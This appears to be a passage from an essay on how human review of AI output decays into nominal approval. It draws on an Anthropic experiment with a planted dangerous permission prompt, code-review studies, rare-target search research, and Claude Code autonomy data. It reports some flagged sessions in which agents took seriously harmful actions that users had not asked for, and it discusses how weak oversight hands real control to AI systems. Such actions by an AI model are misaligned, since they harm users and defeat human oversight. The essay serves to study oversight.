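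Sometimes the codes don't settle whether a claim should be paid. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The patient was a physician and unusually persistent. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so successful appeals would be a poor guide to how many denials were wrong.

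Two Cigna members filed a proposed class action in California in July 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd let part of it go ahead on March 31, 2025. The health plans require a medical director to decide what care is necessary. Drozd held that Cigna could not read them as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which tests whether the allegations would amount to a legal claim if they were true, so he did not decide how the doctors had reviewed insurance claims. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, along with three plaintiffs whose insurance claims had not gone through PxDx, but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and under California's unfair competition law.

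A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12 removed another plaintiff, leaving two. On August 24, the parties proposed a new timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), with arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action running from October 2026 to March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

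### Attention over a long session

A reviewer who has enough time for each item can still stop paying attention after the first few dozen. The largest recent test of this with an AI system comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that, in manual mode, asks the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

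Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they did so about 3% of the time, which is the share of all prompts that users refuse in everyday work, the gap between the catch rate and the refusal rate for harmless commands would have fallen from about 14 percentage points to 2. The late reviews would then have been close to nominal by the definition used earlier.

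The decline could have causes other than fatigue. After fifty harmless prompts, people have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session, not the same people over time. Testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

The setting may have made the testers less careful than usual. They weren't working on their own code, so a destructive command wouldn't have harmed them. But they knew they were being assessed, and the command was meant to be obvious. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger.

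The experiment also tested permission for single actions, not approval of finished deliverables. A clerk looking at a complete purchase order has more information than a programmer looking at one command in the middle of a task. People may also take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, although some of those rejections may be matters of taste. The 5% figure is therefore a warning about long runs of small approvals and should not be used as an estimate for every kind of review.

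Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, though 13.6% is so far below a satisfactory catch rate that modest flaws in the study wouldn't explain the difference.

If the hospital clerk's attention followed a similar pattern, the effect of volume would be severe. A clerk with 40 orders a day would never reach the fiftieth, while for a clerk with 1,200, 96% of the orders would come after it. Short breaks or a second clerk might help, but the hospital would learn very little about the afternoon from an average catch rate measured over the first half hour.

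Some users turn off the interruptions. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. These users' settings show that nobody is checking, whereas a clerk who has stopped reading leaves no visible sign.

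### How people review AI-written code

Public software projects show what happens outside experiments. A programmer who wants to change a project usually submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can discuss before someone merges or closes it. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compares pull requests by people working alone, by people working with an AI agent, and by AI agents under their own accounts, all from the same group of projects over the same periods. The table gives the results for merged changes, with the averages combined across groups of contributors.

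| Who submitted the change | Merged changes | No comment or review from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 140,042 | 19.8% | 3.1 days |
| A person with an AI agent | 19,263 | 79.0% | 0.4 days |
| An AI agent alone | 4,751 | 1.7% | 2.4 days |

The 79% may include changes that someone read. The researchers counted only what other people wrote after the code was submitted, so they would have missed any checks the person working with the agent made before then. A reviewer can also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI agents mainly for easy tasks, which need less discussion.

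Even so, carefulness doesn't easily explain why, among people working with AI, newcomers to a project's code received the fewest comments and reviews. About 87% of their merged changes drew no response from anyone else. Among people working alone, newcomers received more comments and reviews than most established contributors, as one would expect. It is unclear whether the newcomers using AI were merging their own work in projects with no other active developer to review it.

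Changes submitted by agents alone suggest the opposite. Nearly all of them drew a human response, and projects merged only 55% of them. Reviewers may be more careful when they see an agent's name on a change, and may assume that somebody has already checked a change submitted under a person's name.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found less human involvement in a broader set of 33,596 AI-written pull requests. About 61% had no recorded review, and 59% of the rest had only AI reviewers, so a person had reviewed just 16% of the total. Much of this low rate seems to come from which projects use AI agents, because many projects review few pull requests, whoever wrote them. In projects that had both kinds, a person reviewed 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

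The content of human comments did differ in those same projects. About 26% of those on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Excluding these instructions and routine automation commands, AI-written changes received about 0.43 human comments each, and human-written changes received 0.74. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "looks good to me", so they overstate how much evaluation took place.

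This makes it harder to interpret studies that find more discussion of AI-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average than human ones, which the researchers took as a sign of more engaged reviewers. But some of those comments may have been instructions to the agent, and the study also found that agents' changes merged faster on average. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), by contrast, reports slightly more discussion and a longer median time to merge, which would fit more cautious reviewing.

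These results may conflict less than they seem. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes two common outcomes for agents' work, an instant merge or repeated failed attempts. A sample with many simple changes will therefore show faster review and less discussion than one with many difficult changes. Averaging over both kinds of change would hide the instant merges, where nominal review is most likely.

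None of these studies planted faults or measured how many the reviewers caught. They count what Duma and colleagues call review activity, which is closer to behavioural than to effective oversight.

The same gap affects evidence about AI reviewers, which many projects now use to cope with the volume. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) looked at GitHub's Copilot Reviewer. Human-written changes that it had reviewed merged at a rate about 4% higher than those it hadn't, while bot-written changes that it had reviewed merged at a rate about 21% lower. The AI reviewer may have helped people spot poor work, or the bots' work may have been worse to begin with. Someone would have to check the changes themselves, including the merged ones, to find out which.

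## How reliability and trust reduce checking

Even an alert clerk with plenty of time may check less carefully as the ordering system gets better. If the share of wrong orders falls from half to one in a hundred, the clerk can read all morning without finding a mistake. It is then natural to look more briefly and to need more evidence before deciding that an odd-looking order is wrong. Psychologists have measured how much accuracy people lose this way, mostly by asking them to search pictures for objects that seldom appear.

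### Searching for rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported the best-known experiment in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers searched cluttered displays, somewhat like airport X-ray images, and decided whether each contained a target. The targets were equally hard to see in every condition, but volunteers missed 7% of them when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

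*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation of the effect, in which searchers have one threshold for how long they search before concluding that nothing is there and another for how much evidence they need before calling something a target. When targets are rare, people give up sooner and demand more evidence, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

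Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People needed much more evidence to report a target when targets were rare, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity (d′) didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller. Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can be a sign that journals didn't publish weaker results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

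*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) suggests that many of these misses are slips. In its experiment, twenty people each searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next display.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction | False alarms, no correction | Tools missed, correction allowed |
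|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

For people without the key, d′ calculated from the group averages is about 3.7 in all three rows. By that measure, they were as good as ever at telling tools from other objects, even though they missed three times as many.

People who had a key for correcting their answers missed 27% of the rarest tools at first, then corrected nearly two-thirds of those misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that they had often seen the tool but had already answered "no" out of habit and speed. This fits the timings in the group without the key, where people answered about a quarter of a second faster in the run-up to a miss than before a success. They also slowed down just after a miss, although nobody had told them about it.

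Later work suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) had people search simulated luggage, a harder task, and found that they still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce these misses, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right, but it also increased false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people who had to slow down had just started searching later.

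Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained airport screeners as part of their final evaluation. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. Across the studies Caruso and colleagues combined, professionals shifted their thresholds about as much as novices.

It is less certain how well these results carry over to someone approving purchase orders. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took under three seconds per display. Radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, which makes hasty answers less likely, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. The volunteers' position is much closer to that of a clerk who clicks "approve" every three seconds than to that of an engineer who spends half an hour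 on a code change.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every answer whether they were right, probably because repeatedly hearing that "nothing there" was correct teaches them how rare targets are. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) found that people missed more rare targets when they received such feedback, but found no reliable effect without it. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead expand the rare category to include things they would once have left out. A clerk who never hears what became of an order might therefore not become stricter about what counts as a mistake.

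Many people who review AI work do get quick feedback, though. The code runs or the gloves arrive, which seems to confirm that they were right to approve the work. This confirmation is weaker than what the volunteers received, because code can run even when it has a hidden defect.

### Fewer faults get through, but the check is weaker

People still miss fewer targets overall when targets are rarer. Multiplying the rates from the 2005 experiment gives the number missed per 1,000 displays.

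| Displays containing a target | Catch rate | Targets per 1,000 displays | Missed per 1,000 displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 84% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 70% | 10 | 3 |

Missed targets fell from 3.5% to 0.3% of all displays. They became only about 12 times rarer, although targets became 50 times rarer, because the volunteers missed a larger share of the targets that did appear. If the hospital's system improved by as much and its clerk behaved like these volunteers, the wards would receive far fewer wrong orders, even though the clerk would stop 70% of the faulty orders instead of 93%.

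That is worthwhile for gloves and saline, but it can do harm if the worst faults don't become rarer along with the rest. Suppose 1,000 of every 10,000 orders are faulty, including 10 with a dangerous dose. A new version of the system removes 900 of the routine faults but none of the dangerous doses. If the clerk's catch rate falls from 84% to 70% for every kind of fault, the total number of faulty orders that get through drops from 160 to 30, but the number with dangerous doses rises from 1.6 to 3, on average. A manager who counted only the total would see a large improvement and miss the rise in dangerous doses.

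That calculation assumes the clerk's alertness depends on how common faults are overall, but there is evidence that it also depends on how common each kind of fault is. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of luggage searches by players of the phone game Airport Scanner. The players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

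Players of a phone game have nothing at stake, and the rare items may have differed from the common ones in other ways, such as how easy they were to recognise. But the pattern would be worrying in a hospital. If the clerk's alertness to each kind of fault depends on how common that kind is, many dangerous doses were getting through all along, hidden by a good average catch rate that came mostly from catching wrong quantities.

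Targets can be this rare in real screening. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) gives the usual rate in North American breast screening as three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Some signs of cancer are much rarer. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of a distortion in breast tissue structure, which appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

### When a check is worth its cost

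Checking less as faults become rarer can be perfectly sensible. Lijo's model, described earlier, compares the benefit of another minute of looking with its cost. There is a simpler rule for deciding whether to carry out a check at all. Let p be the chance that a deliverable is faulty, h the catch rate, L the loss if a fault gets through, and k the cost of the check. Checking pays if

p × h × L > k

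Suppose 2% of the hospital's orders are faulty, a three-minute check catches 80% of those, and each check costs $1.50 of the clerk's time. If a faulty order usually costs $500 to fix, each check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500, or $8, and is well worth doing. If the system improves until only 0.2% of orders are faulty, the saving falls to 80 cents and the clerk should stop checking. At that same rate, checking a drug order where a mistake would cost $50,000 would still save an average of $80. That check would be worth doing until fewer than about one order in 27,000 was faulty.

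The rule is easy to misuse because a poor check can pass it. A three-second glance costs about 2.5 cents. If it catches 10% of faults, it saves $1 on an average order at the original 2% fault rate, which is 40 times its cost. But the glance leaves the hospital less than $1 better off per order, while the three-minute check leaves it $6.50 better off. The hospital needs to compare its present check with the other checks it could use, as well as with no check.

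The calculation also depends on whose losses the clerk counts. The clerk spends the three minutes checking, but the ward or the patient suffers if the order is wrong. A clerk who counts only the trouble a mistake would cause in the purchasing office will stop checking much too early.

The same reasoning applies to how suspicious the clerk should be after looking. In signal detection theory, someone who wants to keep the total cost of errors low should reject an order when the evidence favours a fault by more than this ratio:

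((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a miss)

If missing a fault is as bad as rejecting a sound order, a reviewer should reject an order on any evidence that favours a fault when half the orders are faulty, but should require evidence that favours a fault by 99 to 1 when one in a hundred is. People who demand stronger evidence as faults get rarer are therefore adjusting in the right direction, provided that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, any evidence that favours a fault is enough to justify rejection even when only 1% of orders are faulty. Missing a lethal dose would be far more than 99 times worse than sending back a sound drug order, which might waste ten minutes.

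Wolfe suggests why people may find it hard to make that allowance. Blueberry pickers do best if they move to the next bush when the yield from the current one drops below the average for the field. Many animals follow this rule when they forage, and so did people in a laboratory version of berry picking. The rule works because one berry is worth about as much as another and nobody needs to find them all. But a radiologist would be making a serious mistake to move on from one patient's scans because other patients' scans had been yielding more. Wolfe leaves open whether radiologists do this.

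### A clean record can come from poor checking

Anyone using the rule needs to know the fault rate, p, and will usually estimate it from the faults reviewers have found. That estimate depends on how well the reviewers checked.

Suppose 2% of the hospital's orders are faulty and the clerk catches 80% of the faults. In 1,000 orders, the clerk finds 16 faults and misses four, so the recorded fault rate is 1.6%, close to the true 2%. A year later, the system is the same, but the clerk trusts it more and catches only 10% of the faults. The clerk now finds two faults in 1,000 orders and misses 18. The recorded fault rate falls to 0.2%, which makes the system look eight times better than it did a year earlier.

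A manager who puts 0.2% into the rule will calculate that when a mistake costs $500, a careful check saves 80 cents on average. That is less than the $1.50 the check costs, so the manager may well tell the clerk to spend less time on orders. In fact, the check still saves $8. As the clerk checks less, checking even less seems more justified. This happens even though the manager's arithmetic is right and nobody has been dishonest or unusually lazy.

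A much better system could produce the same record. If 0.25% of orders were faulty and the clerk still caught 80% of them, the record would also show 0.2%, and only one order in 2,000 would be faulty and get through. The hospital could calculate the true fault rate in either case by dividing the recorded rate by the catch rate, but the record doesn't contain the catch rate.

People who receive the work sometimes notice faults that the reviewer missed. The wards will notice 4,000 boxes of gloves in the corridor, and if their complaints rise from four to 18 per 1,000 orders while the clerk's rejections fall from 16 to two, the clerk is probably missing faults. Complaints are less useful for finding faults that are slow to appear or that look like something else. If a dose is slightly wrong, for example, the patient may just seem not to be responding to treatment. Complaints also reveal faults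 only if people make them, and Cigna expected few of its patients to do so.

### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Experiments with planted targets can show how accuracy changes, but not how people supervise AI systems in their own work as they come to trust them. Some of the most detailed figures on this supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers people using Claude Code, the coding agent whose permission prompts appeared in the experiment on long sessions.

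People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the stretch of work that follows one message from the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight depends on being in a position to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

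The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once they turn approvals off they can only interrupt, so interruptions would rise even if they watched no more closely than before. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more cautiously, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

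Many interruptions have little to do with catching faults. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about what they wanted.

The figures also don't track the same people over time. The comparison covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged at least five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users began with approvals on by default.

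In products that companies build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent actions that served very simple goals, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those that served complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the actions and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so both figures are probably too high. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That may well be true, but it still leaves people less involved in complex work, where mistakes are harder to find.

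In August, when users were approving 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic thought that many were clicking through out of habit. As with the hospital's clerks, an approval rate can't establish that by itself. It is more telling that the same users rejected 39% of plans, which shows that they did not agree to everything they were asked to approve.

Two explanations fit these numbers. Users may have lost vigilance because they have learned from hundreds of harmless prompts that reading them is a waste of time. Or they may have moved their attention to where it does more good. A plan is a better place to catch a misunderstanding than the fortieth command that carries it out, and rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't started.

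Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, gives some support to the second explanation. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Users who seemed to know the subject well gave the agent more freedom. Each of their messages set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. They also got better results. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those led by experts ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those led by novices.

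Here, however, "verify" means only that the researchers found signs such as passing tests, saved changes or a satisfied user. All three would have appeared despite most of the silent defects in the "Looks Fine to Me" experiment. An expert's message also led to about 3,200 words of output, five times as much as a novice's, so experts had far more to check.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about serious faults. People who are sensibly saving their attention for what matters most should still catch a dangerous command, whereas people who have lost vigilance will miss it along with trivial faults. In the closest test, the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a clearly dangerous command. The setting was artificial, but the result counts against the idea that people skim the prompts and stop when one matters.

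Some evidence also comes from real work. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions in which users approved actions themselves, and so could have refused them, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in which an automatic check approved actions. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways. Because all the sessions had been flagged, the 6.3% figure doesn't show how common such harm is overall.

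Users who read plans carefully probably also tend to pay little attention to commands, so they risk missing errors that appear only in the commands. A user may carefully read and approve a plan to "delete the old test data", then click through the command without noticing that it names the wrong folder. The plan was sound, so reading it more carefully would not have caught the error. Likewise, a hospital manager could study next month's ordering plan line by line and never see the order itself, which is for 4,000 boxes.

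### Whether overseeing erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that looking harder may stop helping reviewers. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because the more an automated system does, the less its overseer practises the skills needed to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in 1983 as an irony of automation.

The argument is that people keep the expertise and critical judgement that approval requires by using them, when they look for evidence, weigh alternatives and correct their own mistakes. Someone who only approves finished steps does less of this and gradually loses the ability. Meanwhile, the job gets harder, because as systems improve, the faults that remain are increasingly the rare and difficult ones, which take the most skill to find.

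In the experiments on rare targets, people became less willing to report a target but could still recognise one. Mitchell and colleagues go further and predict that the ability itself declines, which would appear as a fall in d′. The experiments can't test this because a session like Fleck and Mitroff's lasts about 80 minutes, and loss of skill would take months or years. The difference matters in practice because a clerk who has become too trusting may recover after one bad mistake, but concentrating won't help someone who has forgotten how to work out a dose.

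The evidence for the stronger claim is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite decades of automation research, studies linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, and software developers who describe feeling distant from the code they are supposed to review. They also cite an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That study examined writing rather than reviewing, and people whose brains work less hard during an assisted task haven't necessarily lost the ability to do it alone. Direct evidence would come from testing the same reviewers on similar planted faults before and after a year of approving AI work.

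Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt. Users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so they may learn the same about AI agents, and today's problems may be temporary. They give three replies. First, a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions while keeping track of a long plan. Second, reports of declining attention and skill are already appearing. Third, AI systems are changing too fast for people to adjust to them.

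The first reply is strongest for agents that act continuously. It is weaker for a purchase order, a finished document that the clerk can compare with the stock count, as someone might check a search result. The third reply applies to both. After six months of learning which mistakes the ordering system makes, a clerk may have to start again when the supplier replaces the underlying model. The new version's mistakes may also be harder to spot.

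People can improve when they find out what they missed, as participants in the "Looks Fine to Me" experiment seem to have done after seeing their first results. People probably learned to judge search engines in a similar way, since they can often recognize a bad result as soon as they read it. A clerk who approves a faulty order rarely gets this feedback, especially if the fault comes to light weeks later on a ward, where nobody connects it with the approval.

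Adapting also depends on already having some skill. The hospital's present clerk may have spent years writing orders by hand and know from experience how many gloves a ward uses in a week. A clerk who joins after the system arrives may never write one by hand. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who use agents from the start will never develop the knowledge that experts are at risk of losing. The new clerk would learn what a normal order looks like mainly from the system's drafts.

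## Does nominal approval amount to delegating the goal?

A hospital that tells its AI system to "draft today's purchase orders" has kept the job of managing its supplies, at least on paper. If a clerk then approves whatever the system drafts, the hospital might seem no safer than if it had said "keep the hospital stocked" and sent the clerk home. The argument for that view has five steps:

1. Output-directed work is safe because the system's objective ends at the deliverable and a person's judgement decides whether the deliverable takes effect.
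2. Under nominal review, whether a deliverable takes effect hardly depends on its content.
3. The system's choice of output therefore settles what happens.
4. To settle what happens in service of a standing aim, one that has no last step, is to hold that aim by delegation.
5. So the workflow has the same safety properties as one in which people openly gave the system the aim.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI companies in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They use "Handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of research work, review and decisions to AI agents. They want companies to report which decisions they reserve for people and whether those people form their own judgement. Otherwise a company could list a decision as reserved for people while its staff rubber-stamped whatever the agents proposed.

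The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. The argument's first step gives two reasons for safety, and nominal review removes only one of them, the person's judgement. The system's objective still ends where it did before. The dispute is mainly over how reassuring that is, but the argument's intermediate steps also need some repair.

### When approval stops depending on content

Suppose the system drafts an order for 4,000 boxes of gloves when the hospital needs 400. Clerk A, who approves 20% of faulty orders and 98.6% of sound ones, would probably reject it. Clerk B, who rejects 3% of orders at random, would have a 97% chance of approving the order whether it was for 4,000 boxes or 400.

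The system's choice settles what happens only if the reviewer ignores the content and also nearly always approves. A clerk who tossed a coin over each order would ignore its content too, but would reject about half of the system's drafts. A clerk who rejected everything would leave the system with no influence.

Even Clerk B might reject an order for a piano. A nominal reviewer usually approves anything within some range, and the width of that range matters. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, quote the economist Herbert Simon, who described workers as letting a boss choose their tasks only within an "area of acceptance". The hospital clerk lets the software choose in the same way, and the area of acceptance grows as the clerk checks less. It might start as 350 to 450 boxes and end as anything that looks like an order for gloves.

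The essay *rubber stamp errors* argues that an approver who never refuses may still have control. A "powerful rubber stamp" approves everything because the prospect of refusal deters people from making bad proposals. For example, a finance director who has never turned down a budget may still have shaped every budget submitted. With a "powerless" rubber stamp, whoever makes the proposals makes the decisions.

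This works only if the approver is likely to notice a bad proposal and that likelihood affects what gets proposed. Clerk A is likely to notice one, but Clerk B isn't, and random refusals give nobody a reason to draft better orders. A powerful rubber stamp is therefore effective review with a high approval rate. The hospital's system would also have to be able to learn from refusals, or even Clerk A's vigilance would not affect its drafts.

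### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole built an economic model of how control passes from the person who approves to the person who proposes. A principal has *formal authority*, the right to decide, and a subordinate suggests projects. The subordinate learns each project's payoffs with probability e, and the principal learns them with probability E. Raising E takes the principal more effort. An informed principal picks the project with the highest personal benefit, B. An uninformed principal accepts the subordinate's suggestion, because picking blindly could turn out much worse.

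The suggestion is worth αB to the principal on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the subordinate's favourite project suits the principal. The principal's expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of E

The subordinate has *real authority*, or effective control over the decision, whenever the subordinate is informed and the principal isn't. That happens with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is.

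Suppose the hospital's system has a usable proposal 90% of the time. If the clerk understands 80% of cases well enough to choose independently, the system's choice decides 18% of cases. If the clerk understands only 5% that well, the system's choice decides about 86%. The hospital's rules are the same in both scenarios, and the clerk has the right to refuse any order.

The formula also shows why a sensible principal lets this happen. The benefit of raising E slightly is proportional to (1 − eα)B. With e at 0.9, improving α from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts this from 0.55B to about 0.15B, so the principal has much less reason to investigate better suggestions. Overload also discourages investigation, by making it harder for the principal to become informed. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a principal with too many activities to oversee "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects".

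The subordinate in this model has private interests, such as career prospects or an easier workload, while an ordering system may have none. Control still passes to the system, because the cause is the clerk's ignorance. But a self-interested subordinate's bad proposals would tend to favour the subordinate, while a misread stock count could make an order too large or too small.

An informed clerk can also lose control at an earlier stage. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that whoever selects the evidence and alternatives can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. The paper treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone senior. A clerk who sees one draft from one supplier can refuse it but can't choose a better offer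 that the system left out.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) has a category, "mediated environments", for AI agents that can affect the outside world only through people who interpret their outputs, make a decision or act. The hospital's system fits this category while the clerk is deciding whether to approve each order. Once the clerk approves everything, the system still formally fits the category, but in practice it places the orders.

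### Calculators, translations and one-off plans

Delegating a goal takes *discretion*, which means that several outputs would be acceptable and would have different consequences. Acting on unchecked output is not enough. Suppose a nurse uses a pocket calculator to multiply a patient's weight by a dose per kilogram, trusts the answer and gives the drug. An error could kill the patient, and nobody would catch it. But the nurse has not delegated a goal to the calculator, because the numbers the nurse entered fixed the answer.

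Unread output can be very dangerous even when no goal has been delegated. Suppose a hospital has an AI system translate a leaflet into Spanish and prints the translation, although nobody on the staff reads Spanish. If the system left the English word "once" in "once a day", a patient might take eleven tablets, because "once" is Spanish for eleven. The hospital has still delegated a task. The translation allows a little discretion, but the original leaflet fixes what it should tell patients, and the job ends when the text is ready. The hospital would be closer to delegating a goal if it asked for whatever wording got the most patients to take their tablets, and had the system revise the leaflet every month according to the results.

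A one-off plan can give a system far more discretion. Suppose the hospital asks for a plan to halve its supply costs and carries out all forty pages without working out what they will do. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* discusses a more ambitious case, in which people ask an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. The post suggests that the plan would probably work by having goal-seeking agents acquire power, even if the oracle was honest and never acted itself, because the problem is how it chooses the plan. That depends on the method it uses, and a system that looked only at how other hospitals had cut costs would probably produce a much tamer plan.

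The plan stops changing once it is printed, however the system chose it. If the main supplier goes bankrupt in March, staff following the plan will still try to order from it in June. The hospital has handed over one very large decision. The system can keep pursuing the aim only if the results come back to it and affect what it produces next. A single line in the plan, such as "if costs have not fallen by June, ask the system for a new plan", can create this *loop through results*.

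### Orders that respond to their own results

The hospital's orders already have such a loop. Each approved order changes the stock, and the next draft depends on the stock. Suppose the system uses the simplest possible rule:

order = target − stock

If the target is 400 boxes of gloves and 300 are on the shelves, the AI drafts an order for 100. If a burst pipe ruins 200 of those boxes overnight, it drafts an order for 300. Each day's objective is complete once the AI drafts that day's order, but together the orders keep the stock near 400, much as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature.

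Now suppose somebody enters the target as 4,000. With 300 boxes on the shelves, the system drafts an order for 3,700. Clerk A would probably stop it, but Clerk B approves it. The storekeeper sends the surplus back, which leaves 300 boxes again, so the next morning the system drafts another order for 3,700. To the storekeeper, this would look like resistance, although the rule contains nothing about storekeepers. The orders continue until somebody corrects the target or switches off the program.

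*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to distinguish an effect like this from an aim. It defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if it learned that those actions had different effects. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and usually finds cheese on the right. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left and the mouse learns of the change, it goes left. A rock that blocks a pipe also has an effect, because it reduces the flow of water, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

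A thermostat is a borderline case. If engineers replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold, so on its own it fails the test. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

If the hospital clerk started halving every order, and the system had records showing this, its drafts would help reveal its objective. When the shelves need 100 boxes, a system whose objective is a correct draft would still write "100", while one whose objective is full shelves would write "200" so that 100 arrive. The simple rule is output-directed by this test. Its drafts would grow as the stock ran down, but it would always produce the same draft for a given level of stock.

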